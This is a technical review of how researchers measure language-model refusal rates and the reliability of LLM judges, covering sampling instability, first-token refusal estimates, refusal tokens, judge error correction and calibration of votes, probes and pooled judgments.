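When there are thousands of replies, researchers usually use a language model or a list of phrases to decide which ones count as refusals, and either can mislabel a reply. Running such a classifier again on the same reply shows how consistent its label is, but not whether the label is correct.

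The refusal rate needs a definition when each prompt has several replies, and *MCP Safety Training* (2025) distinguishes three. The mean rate is the share of all replies that refuse, the majority rate is the share of prompts with more refusals than compliant replies, and the strict rate is the share of prompts that the model refuses every time. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 prompts ten times each. It refuses 80 prompts every time, 15 prompts nine times and 5 prompts twice. The mean rate is 94.5%, the majority rate is 95% and the strict rate is 80%. The strict rate tends to fall as the number of runs grows, because each extra run is another chance for the model to comply.

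### Twenty replies to each prompt

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026, first released in December 2025) measured how often refusals change from one sample to the next. The study tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, 491 from the AdvBench dataset and 385 from HarmBench. Each model answered every request with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for 20 replies per request from each model and 70,080 in total. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

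Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a prompt's replies that have the most common label, so it is an agreement rate. The flip rate is the share of prompts whose replies do not all have the same label.

| Model | Flip rate at temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
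| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Average | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

The last column is higher partly because it covers more replies, and a single reply labeled differently from the rest counts as a flip. A prompt with a 95% refusal rate has a 23% chance of flipping at least once in five runs and a 64% chance in twenty. Flip rates from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

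At temperature 0, the replies should be identical, but small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations can change them. Llama's five replies matched character for character on 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen2.5's on only 17.6%.

Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with an average stability index of 0.57, compared with 0.99 for requests about self-harm. The ranking is safer to rely on than the exact values, because Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and the category figures imply that slightly more prompts were unstable than the study reports for any one model.

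### What a single run misses

Most safety benchmarks run each prompt once. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared one randomly chosen reply per prompt with the majority label of all 20 replies and found that a single run misclassifies about 7.6% of prompts. When the temperature was fixed and the reference was the majority label of five replies, the error rate was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

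This error adds no information beyond the stability index. A reply drawn at random from the 20 has the most common label with a probability equal to the index, so the error is 1 minus the average index. The error also depends on which judge model labels the replies. The 7.6% figure uses labels from Llama 3.1 70B. With labels from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tested model's average index was 0.944, which implies an error of 5.6%.

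"Misclassified" is also a strong word for a prompt that the model refuses 12 times out of 20, because neither label describes it well. The average refusal rate over a whole benchmark suffers much less, since one reply per prompt gives an unbiased estimate and the errors largely cancel. If $\bar{S}$ is the average index over five replies and $N$ is the number of prompts, the standard error from sampling is at most about

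$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar{S}}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.058}{876}} \approx 0.008$$

at temperature 1, or 0.8 percentage points. Larsen warns that evaluators with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. That is a real risk for single prompts and for close comparisons between models, but not for a large difference in average rates.

How often a model refuses a given prompt matters when many users send similar requests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) argues that benchmarks that run each prompt once cannot estimate how many failures to expect under sustained use. Even five refusals in five runs are compatible with a model that complies 45% of the time, by the earlier bound for unanimous votes.

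### How labelling errors become flips

Suppose that a model refuses a prompt every time, but the judge mislabels each reply with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ replies get mixed labels is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n-\varepsilon^n$$

If the judge mislabels 1% of replies, the chance of at least one error is 4.9% for five replies and 18% for twenty. These figures are almost exactly Gemma's flip rates at temperature 0 and over all 20 replies, so in principle the judge's errors alone could produce those rates even if the model never changed its behaviour.

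Larsen measured some of this noise. When a model's replies are identical, any difference between their labels must come from the judge. Among prompts with five identical replies at temperature 0, the Claude judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen2.5. Over all temperatures, it gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama replies and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen2.5 replies. The Qwen2.5 figure corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.8%. If that error rate applied equally to every prompt, judge noise alone would cause a flip rate of 31%, more than the 26.3% that Larsen measured. The noise must therefore be concentrated on a limited number of borderline replies.

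The Claude judge agreed with itself on more than 96% of these pairs, but with the Llama judge on only 89.1% of the replies that both labelled. A misreading that a judge makes every time shifts the refusal rate and can hide real changes in behaviour, but it does not cause flips.

The judges most often disagreed over replies that the Llama judge labeled refusals and the Claude judge labeled partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the flips were between refusing and partly complying. Counting it as full compliance instead lowered the rate to 17.8%.

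Larsen also kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, which lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5% for the two models whose replies both had labelled. Larsen points out that this drop doesn't measure judge error, because the filter also removes real borderline behaviour. The filter also leaves fewer replies per prompt, which by itself lowers the flip rate.

### Larger models and their own predictions

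*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) studied four larger models: Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5.2, and versions 4 and 4.5 of Claude Sonnet. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5, then received the request in a fresh conversation. The study therefore measured verbalized confidence about future behaviour and checked each prediction against the model's own reply.

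Prediction accuracy ranged from 80.0% for Llama, with an ECE of 0.216, to 95.7% for Sonnet 4.5, with an ECE of 0.017. Accuracy was only 56% to 79% on requests that a model refused some of the time. Counting only full refusals as refusals cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 88.9% to 56.8%.

Gondil tested three wordings of each request, and three replies can only give a refusal rate of 0, 33%, 67% or 100%. This mostly explains why Gondil found almost no requests with a rate between 40% and 60%, a result Gondil takes to mean that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. Testing whether large models are really more decisive than the small ones in Larsen's study would require more replies per request.

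### The first token as a forecast

Sampling and labelling whole replies is slow, so researchers often look at how a reply is likely to begin. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) adds up the probabilities of a set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens that typically open a refusal:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t$$

For many models, the main token in this set is "I", as in "I can't help with that". According to *SDialog* (2025), Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most probable token was "Here", at 0.26. *Steering to Say No* (2026) uses the log-odds of such a sum to detect changes in a model's tendency to refuse that are too small to change whether it refuses.

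The actual refusal rate depends on what follows. If $r_t$ is the share of replies starting with token $t$ that turn out to be refusals, the rate is

$$\sum_t p_t\, r_t$$

The first-token estimate assumes that $r_t$ is 1 for every token in the set and 0 for all others. The made-up numbers in the table show how this assumption can fail for the locked car question.

| First token | Probability | Share of these replies that refuse | Contribution to the refusal rate |
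|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.60 | 70% | 0.42 |
| Anything else | 0.40 | 25% | 0.10 |

The first-token estimate of the refusal rate is 0.60, and the true rate is 0.52. The estimate wrongly counts as refusals the 18% of replies that begin with words like "I can see why that's stressful" and go on to help. It misses the 10% that begin with words like "Locked cars are frustrating" and end by declining. These errors partly cancel, so the estimate is off by only 8 points even though it misjudges 28% of the replies. In real refusals, the decisive word often comes late. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows ten refusals from Qwen2.5 7B in which the third token is "sorry" and the seventh is the start of "cannot", "can't" or "don't".

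Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, used sampled replies to questions about hazardous knowledge to check how well the opening token indicates a refusal. "I" opened 99.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. From the published counts, 11.6% of all its replies began with "I", close to the 10.1% that were refusals. Qwen3 8B rarely refused: 2.0% of its replies began with a refusing token and 1.3% were refusals. When refusals are rare, even a few misleading openings make a refusal rate estimated from opening tokens much too high. Refusals were labeled by matching phrases such as "I cannot", so some of the agreement between opening tokens and labels is built in.

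Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, got a less favourable result when they compared the probability of the opening "I can't" with a language model's labels for 11,000 full replies from Llama 3.2 3B. The AUROC was 0.764. The probability was extremely low even for prompts that the model refused, so it may rank prompts but cannot serve as a refusal rate. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a list of refusal phrases, which covers more wordings. Such a list still misses any phrase that isn't on it, and it counts some probability twice if it includes both "I cannot" and a longer phrase that starts the same way.

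The estimate also applies to only one answer format. Epifantsev and colleagues took questions that Llama usually refused and presented them as multiple choice. The probability of "I" was about 0.5, and adding an instruction to reply with a single letter lowered it to about 0.05. An evaluator who measures refusal in one format could therefore be badly wrong about another. Measuring only the first token can also miss refusals. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the answer letter with the highest first-token probability often differs from what the model goes on to write, including when it refuses.

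In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) gave a simple classifier the probabilities of all possible first tokens instead of choosing tokens by hand. It identified refusals with an F1 of at least 0.987 for all seven models, even though two of them returned only their top 20 tokens. However, the labels were based on the prompts, so every AdvBench request counted as a refusal, whatever the model would have replied. Most of the other chats were harmless. The test therefore shows that first tokens separate clearly harmful requests from ordinary ones, but it provides little evidence about borderline prompts, where refusals vary most. Kainan and Zychlinski also inserted an empty reasoning section before the two reasoning models' replies, so the result may not hold when those models reason.

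### Tokens trained to announce a refusal

A developer can also train a model to mark its decision at the start of each reply. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on replies that begin with one of two special tokens, one for refusing and one for responding. The operator can then change how often the model refuses, without retraining it, by adjusting a threshold on the refusal token's probability.

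The team tested this on CoCoNot, a set of 1,379 requests. The model should answer 379 of them and decline the other 1,000, for reasons that include safety, missing information and false premises. The table compares the token with a judge's label for the full reply.

| Token | Judge: refused | Judge: responded |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,019 | 29 |
| Respond | 46 | 277 |

The token implies a refusal rate of 76.4%, and the judge's labels give 77.7%. As in the made-up example, opposite errors nearly cancel. The token and the label disagreed on 5.5% of replies, and 14% of the replies that began with the "respond" token were refusals. Another 29 replies began with the refusal token but were not labeled refusals. Many of these answered requests for a personal opinion. The model would write that it has no opinions, then describe the general consensus.

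The special token also made the model's behaviour more stable. In five runs per request, the model gave the same type of reply every time for 87% of requests, compared with 81% for a model trained without the token. But the token's probability should not be read as a refusal rate. Jain and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 when they compared the probability with how often the token appeared, and 0.27 when they compared it with how often the model refused. Temperature scaling reduced the error for refusals only to 0.23.

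An operator can still choose a threshold by its results. When the threshold was lowered to 0.1, the model refused 22.8% of acceptable requests, up from 13.3%. A version with a separate token for each type of refusal allowed finer control. Lowering the threshold for the two types that the model most often missed raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946, and wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

### How accurate refusal labels are

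Phrase lists tend to miss refusals. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, tested one on 200 replies from 32 models. The list caught only 56.4% of the refusals, though 93.0% of the replies it flagged were refusals. A fine-tuned judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But the phrase list in *RefusalBench* (2026) matched a panel of three judges on 97.3% of 150 prompts, so a list can work well if the models tested refuse in predictable words.

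Language models used as judges more often label a reply a refusal when it isn't one than miss a real refusal. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), when two judges agreed, their label matched a human reader's on 91.0% of 89 mostly difficult replies, and seven of the eight errors were false refusals. A panel in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* matched people on 45 of 50 replies, and all five errors were false refusals. Jain and colleagues' judge mostly missed refusals instead. It made 13 errors on 150 replies, and 12 were qualified answers that the CoCoNot rules count as refusals.

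Most of these disputes are about replies that hedge or only partly comply, and people disagree about them too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of human annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of replies. Errors can be far more common when a task leads models to hedge. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) asked models for ratings on a scale and rechecked 218,901 replies that a small judge had labelled as refusals. The check flagged 36.5% of them as probably mislabelled, mostly because the reply gave a rating after a long disclaimer.

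If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates, a standard formula corrects the measured refusal rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the measured rate, $q_1$ is the share of refusals that the judge recognizes, and $q_0$ is the share of other replies that it labels correctly. Take a judge with $q_1 = 0.98$ and $q_0 = 0.95$. A measured rate of 90% on harmful requests becomes 91.4%, which hardly matters. A measured rate of 6% on harmless requests becomes 1.1%, so nearly all the apparent over-refusal was labelling error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for a weak judge. If $q_0$ and $q_1$ are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and an error of one point in the measured rate becomes five.

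The correction also assumes that the error rates hold for the replies being classified. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a judge overstated the refusal rate by 4.1 points for text requests and 7.8 points for requests with images, though the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* lists a refusal rate of 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 on harmless requests. A rate that low is possible only if the classifier almost never mistakes an ordinary answer for a refusal, so an error rate of several percent measured on hedged replies would not apply there.

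These checks give one error rate for a whole set of replies, so an evaluator cannot use them to decide which labels to review. A search found no study that measures the calibration of a refusal classifier's own probabilities.

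## Language models as judges of answers

Researchers have studied the confidence of judges more closely than that of refusal classifiers. Developers use judges to rank models, to pick the best of several replies, and to provide a training reward. Many judges score answers on a scale, which has more possible values than a "safe" or "unsafe" label, so their token probabilities can contain a lot of information that the written score leaves out.

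### The judgment distribution

Suppose two chatbots answer the question about the locked car, and a judge scores each reply from 1 to 9. Just before it writes a score, the judge assigns a probability to each digit. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) calls these probabilities the judgment distribution. The numbers in this example are made up.

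| Score | Probability for reply A | Probability for reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Most likely score** | 7 | 7 |
| **Mean score** | 7.3 | 6.6 |

At a temperature of 0, the judge writes "7" both times and the replies tie. The mean weights each score $s$ by its probability,

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s=1}^{9} s\,p_s$$

and puts reply A ahead by 0.7 points. Resampling would find the same difference more slowly. If the judge scored each reply once at a temperature of 1, A would get the higher score 57% of the time, the replies would tie 32% of the time, and B would win the remaining 11%. Averaging ten scores per reply would put A ahead about 98% of the time, but that takes twenty calls instead of two.

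Wang and colleagues compared the mean score with the most likely score for GPT-4o and three open-weight judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested the judges on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions with human preferences between answers. The judges scored answers separately, scored both in one prompt, or chose the better one, each with and without a reasoning chain. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

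Most of the gain came from breaking ties, at least when the judges scored answers separately. The table shows RewardBench results without a reasoning chain, counting each tie as half right.

| Judge | Accuracy of most likely score | Accuracy of mean | Pairs tied on most likely score | Accuracy of mean on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

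For GPT-4o, breaking ties with the mean should add 0.17 × (72 − 50), or 3.7 points, which is nearly all of the 4.0-point gain. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points of its 7.1-point gain. The two methods were about equally accurate on pairs without a tie. Across the four judges, the gain was 8 to 19 points on maths and coding pairs but only 1 to 4 points on safety pairs.

Taking the mean is still necessary on a finer scale. When GPT-4o scored from 1 to 99, its most likely scores tied slightly more often than on the coarser scale (20% of pairs), because it tends to choose round numbers. In one test, it gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036 and each neighbouring number 0.002. On this scale, the mean was slightly less accurate for GPT-4o, and its accuracy did not change for Llama.

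The distribution can also provide a confidence in the comparison. With $D$ as the difference between two independently drawn scores and $\sigma$ as its standard deviation, Wang and colleagues use

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[D]}{\mathbb{E}|D| + \sigma(D)}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. For the two replies, $c$ is 0.36, which corresponds to a 68% chance that A is better. The most likely scores can only say that A wins, B wins or the two tie. On MT-Bench, replacing them with the mean reduced GPT-4o's mean squared error against human preferences from 0.145 to 0.097.

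### Scores after a reasoning chain

A reasoning chain narrows the judge's distribution over scores. When GPT-4o scored single answers on RewardBench, the standard deviation averaged 0.103 without a chain and 0.039 with one, on a 0-to-1 scale. With a chain, the mean is usually close to the most likely score, so using the mean instead helps less.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. These are RewardBench results using the mean.

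| Judge | Scoring answers separately, with → without a chain | Choosing the better answer, with → without a chain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% → 88.0% | 88.6% → 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% → 79.3% | 74.2% → 68.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% → 72.1% | 63.9% → 59.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.6% → 75.2% | 69.7% → 48.8% |

Dropping the chain of thought helped every judge that scored answers separately. Across both scoring formats and all test sets, it helped in 30 of 40 cases. But small models needed the chain to choose between two answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing answers directly is harder, so a small model gains more from reasoning through the comparison than it loses in information from the distribution. Asking a small model to score both answers in one prompt avoided much of the loss from dropping the chain, perhaps because the two scores serve as intermediate steps.

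These results compare a direct score with a score after one chain, which the judge wrote at a temperature of 0. If the judge sampled its chains $r$, the variance of its score $S$ would have two parts:

$$\text{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(S \mid r)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[S \mid r])$$

The spread of 0.039 covers only the first part, the uncertainty left once a chain is complete. If the total spread remained at 0.103, about 86% of the variance would lie between chains, and a single run could not measure it. Averaging over several chains might recover that information, but the study did not test this.

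### Comparing answers in both orders

A judge's choice between two answers can depend on which one it reads first. Developers therefore often run the comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Recording a tie discards information, just as keeping only the most likely score does. Suppose the judge prefers answer A with a probability of 0.9 when A comes first, but prefers B with a probability of 0.55 when B comes first. The developer would record a tie, even though the judge's probability of preferring A averages 0.675 across the two orders.

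Combining the probabilities before choosing a winner raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1% when the model reasoned and could also declare a tie. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 88.1% to 88.4%, presumably because its verdicts rarely conflicted.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to make judges more consistent. To compare two answers, it adds up the probabilities of each outcome over both orders of the answers and picks the outcome with the largest sum. To score one answer, it asks for a score on a 100-point scale and takes the probability-weighted mean. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B contradicted itself with ordinary judging and with TrustJudge.

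| Type of contradiction | Ordinary judging | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Scores conflict with the direct comparison | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| A group of five answers contains an inconsistent ranking | 15.2% | 4.4% |

A ranking is inconsistent if, for example, the judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. It is also inconsistent if A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie. Most of the inconsistencies came from ties.

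The method's greater consistency is weaker evidence of better judgment than these drops suggest. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be almost perfectly consistent but often wrong. Equal scores also count as a conflict whenever the comparison names a winner, so a method that produces fewer ties will usually have fewer conflicts. A simpler probability-weighted score already reduced conflicts to 15.8%. The share of comparisons matching the human-checked labels rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%.

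Training a model to reason may also make it a less consistent judge. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had score conflicts on 58.8% of pairs, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary version. TrustJudge suggests that training on maths damaged the model's ability to judge, but this comparison covers only two models.

### Overconfident judges

Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence, ten votes at a temperature of 0.7, and token probability in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first released in August 2025. The judges chose between two answers to each of 350 JudgeBench questions, one correct and one with a subtle error. The table shows five of the eight models for which they measured all three signals.

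| Judge | Accuracy of ten votes | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of ten votes | ECE of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26.4% | 34.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56% | 32.7% | 42.3% | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39.3% | 47.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 47.4% | 54.3% | 53.5% |

The expected calibration error of votes and of token probability differed by at most 4.3 points for any of the eight models. The theory predicts a small difference here, because the required format puts the verdict before the explanation, so most of these models answered without reasoning. Both signals put GPT-4.1's average confidence at about 98%, although it was right on 63% of the pairs. DeepSeek-R1 normally reasons before it answers, so its votes can add information. Its accuracy was 77% to 78% in single runs, and voting raised it to 85%.

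The results for the weaker judges are hard to interpret. Mistral Nemo was right on only about 20% of the pairs, so reversing all its verdicts would have made it one of the better judges. This may be because the scoring required the right verdict in both orders, in which case guessing would be right 25% of the time, but the paper describes no such rule.

Tian and colleagues also tried a "fuser", a model that reads the verdicts and explanations of several judges before giving its own. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and ECE fell from 11.8% to 6.4%. Part of this gain comes from combining judges, since a majority vote among them was right 80.0% of the time, with an ECE of 10.8%. Only four of the twelve fusers were more accurate than the vote. The worst, GPT-4o, was right on 49.7% of the pairs. A developer would need labelled examples to check whether a particular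 fuser is better than a vote.

### Votes and probes for judges that reason

At Meta, Radharapu and colleagues studied judges that write a reasoning chain before the verdict. They compared ten votes at a temperature of 0.7 with the judge's stated confidence and with a probe. The probe is a linear function of the judge's activations at the last token in a middle layer. They trained it on 4,000 labelled comparisons to predict whether the verdict is correct, using the Brier score as the loss. They also prompted the judge to mention any doubts in its reasoning, which may give the probe more information.

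Half of the training examples were preferences of real chatbot users, and the other half had objectively correct answers. The probe was not trained on JudgeBench or RewardBench, so they test how well it performs under distribution shift. The table gives the ECE for two judges. The accuracies come from the runs with stated confidence.

| Judge and test set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Ten votes | Probe |
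|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, user preferences | 66% | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 64% | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 89% | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, user preferences | 67% | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 80% | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 94% | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

Llama's votes were poorly calibrated on the two harder sets because they agreed too often. If the votes were overconfident throughout, adding ECE to accuracy gives their average agreement, which is about 0.88 on user preferences and 0.87 on JudgeBench. On RewardBench, accuracy happens to be close to that level, so the votes look well calibrated. Llama's agreement apparently changed little with test difficulty, so an operator could not use it to detect that the judge had moved to harder material.

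On JudgeBench, Qwen's votes were instead underconfident, with an average agreement of about 0.60, assuming the majority was as accurate as a single run. Even coin flips average 0.62 over ten votes, so some runs may have ended without a winner. The Qwen judges scored both answers and could give them equal scores, whereas the Llama judges named the better answer directly. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model family, but the answer format could also explain it.

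The main results include no token probabilities. These would be hard to use with such judges because the verdict token mostly repeats the conclusion of the reasoning chain, as it does in reasoning guards. Contextual and batch calibration do not apply directly to an output with many tokens.

An appendix tests token probability, but only for ranking on JudgeBench. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.64 across seven judges, so for some it was no better than chance. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, scored higher for all seven, from 0.54 to 0.67. The paper does not specify whether the token figures cover only the verdict or the whole chain.

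The probe's advantage is also mainly in calibration. For Llama 70B on JudgeBench, its ECE was roughly half that of stated confidence, but the AUROC was 0.58 for both. For Qwen 32B, the AUROC was 0.71 for the probe and 0.69 for stated confidence. The probe was trained on 4,000 labels, while the votes and stated confidence were left unadjusted. Fitting a calibration curve to them with the same labels would be a fairer test and might close much of the calibration gap.

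### Hard and easy test sets

The probe transferred well to JudgeBench, where it had the lowest ECE for all six judges with a conventional architecture. On RewardBench, stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe for all six. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the RewardBench result to the probe's underconfidence. It was trained on comparisons that the judges often got wrong, so it rarely assigns high confidence. If it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence in Llama 70B's RewardBench verdicts was about 0.82, while 89% of those verdicts were right.

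Stated confidence has the reverse problem. It is high almost everywhere, which suits an easy test set and fails on a hard one.

Unnecessary reviews usually do less harm than missed errors, so the probe would often be the safer choice for an operator who does not know how hard the incoming cases will be. The probe needs only one run of the judge, but it requires access to the judge's activations, and developers may have to retrain it whenever they update the judge.

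### Aggregating repeated judgments

Majority voting treats a 7–5 split and a 12–0 split alike. This matters most when a tie is a possible verdict, since a narrow majority may be a sign that neither answer is better. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead fit a small statistical model to the vote counts. Suppose that $n$ votes include $a$ for answer A, $b$ for answer B and $t$ ties. The model calculates

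$$u = \frac{\beta}{2}\ln\frac{a+1}{b+1}, \qquad \eta = \eta_0 + \gamma\ln\frac{t+1}{n+1}$$

and assigns probabilities to A, B and a tie in proportion to $e^u$, $e^{-u}$ and $e^\eta$. The developer fits $\beta$, $\eta_0$ and $\gamma$ to a small set of labelled pairs. The verdict is the one with the lowest expected error, where naming the wrong winner costs 2 points and confusing a winner with a tie costs 1.

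With made-up settings of $\beta = 1$, $\eta_0 = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, seven votes for A, four for B and one tie give probabilities of 0.35 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.43 for a tie, so the verdict is a tie even though A has a majority of the votes. If eleven votes favour A and one is a tie, A's probability is 0.65 and A wins.

On safety pairs from RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, this method had an average error of 0.285 and an accuracy of 72% with twelve votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.402 and 63% for a majority vote. Going from four votes to twelve improved the fitted method but raised the majority vote's error from 0.373 to 0.402, possibly because twelve votes split evenly less often than four. If an even split counts as a tie, larger samples produce fewer ties, even when a tie is the right answer.

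Weighting each vote by the model's confidence in its output did not help; the error was 0.405. Dadkhahi and colleagues found that the probability distribution over ratings is sharply peaked once the reasoning chain is complete, as it is with reasoning guards. The probabilities of the chains also vary little.

Part of the improvement comes from learning how the test labels ties. The researchers count any two rejected answers as a tie, even if one is clearly worse. A judge that picks the less bad answer is then marked wrong, and the fitted model can learn to correct for this. Whether this correction is useful depends on whether the operator's own system treats two bad answers as equal.

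Some form of tuning is hard to avoid, though, because the share of ties depends heavily on the prompt. With three similar prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared ties in 12%, 21% and 38% of its judgments on the same translations. Banning ties creates a different problem, because Gemini then favoured the first of two translations that people considered equally good by a margin of 14.5%, compared with 3.1% when it could declare a tie.

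About 60 to 80 labelled pairs were enough to fit the model, but the settings did not transfer reliably. Settings fitted on translation usually worked poorly on RewardBench 2, and vice versa. Settings fitted on factual questions transferred badly even to other parts of RewardBench 2 with a similar mix of labels. An operator who moves a judge to a new task should therefore label a new sample.

### Pooling the distributions of several judges

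Asking several judges can reveal errors that repeated runs of one judge would not, provided that the judges make different mistakes. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, combine the score distributions of six small open-weight judges before they calculate a final score. A small network looks at each judge's distribution for the answer in question and assigns judge $j$ a weight $\alpha_j$. The pooled probability of score $k$ is

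$$q_k \propto \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \alpha_j \ln p_k^{(j)}\Big)$$

where $T$ is 0.7, which sharpens the result. The final score is the mean of the pooled distribution.

Multiplying probabilities in this way lets one judge nearly rule out a score by giving it a low probability. Suppose one judge gives a score of 5 a probability of 0.6 and a score of 4 a probability of 0.4, while an equally weighted judge gives them 0.01 and 0.99. A plain average would give the 5 a probability of 0.31, but the pooled value is 0.05. If the judges reasoned before scoring, their distributions would often be as narrow as the second judge's, and one wrong chain of reasoning could then dominate the result unless the network detected it and gave that judge a low weight.

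The main test covers ten combinations of dataset and scoring scale. The pooled scores had an average rank correlation of 0.383 with human scores, compared with 0.304 when all six judges had equal weight. The best single judge in each combination averaged 0.341, and the pooled scores' lead over it could be due to chance. With six more combinations added, the pooled scores beat the best single judge in 12 of 16, and the average gain across all 16 was 0.039. The best single judge is a demanding baseline because the researchers identified it for each combination with hindsight. Even so, a correlation below 0.4 is modest for a method that runs six judges, and an operator with enough labels to find the best judge could get most of the benefit from that judge alone.

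### When people disagree

A judge's votes can split because it is unsure which answer people prefer, or because people themselves disagree. When people disagree, the judge's calibration depends on how the test set settles the disagreement, as it does with disputed safety labels. If 60% of users prefer reply A and the majority vote of five randomly chosen users sets the label, the label will be B 32% of the time. A judge that always chose A would match the label on only 68% of such pairs, so its unanimous votes would be overconfident by 32 points.

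Such disagreement is common. Dadkhahi and colleagues compared each of eight people who rated Chinese-to-English translations with the majority of the others. The raters chose A, B or a tie for each pair of translations, and each person matched the majority on only 50% to 61% of the pairs. With twelve votes and the fitted model, Gemini matched the majority more often than seven of the eight people did. The comparison favours Gemini, because the researchers used consensus labels to tune how its votes were combined, and the people had no such help.

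Wang, Zhang and Choi tested whether a judge's uncertainty reflects human disagreement by comparing the spread of its judgment distribution with the spread of human opinions. On 961 MT-Bench pairs with several human ratings each, the rank correlation for GPT-4o was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on how it judged the answers and whether it reasoned first. The correlation was slightly higher without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B showed no correlation when it chose between two answers directly.

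The result also depended on what people were rating. On HelpSteer2, where several people score the same answer, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.36 for correctness and 0.24 for helpfulness, but about zero for complexity and verbosity. On a related set of preference pairs, position bias was severe and the judges' uncertainty did not track human disagreement at all. A wide distribution is therefore only a weak sign that people would disagree.

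A judge's scores also rarely form the two peaks that would appear if half of readers considered a reply excellent and half considered it dangerous. GPT-4o's scores from 1 to 9 almost always formed a single peak. Even if the judge represented such a division, the mean would hide it, since a reply with equal numbers of 1s and 9s has the same mean as one that everybody scores 5.

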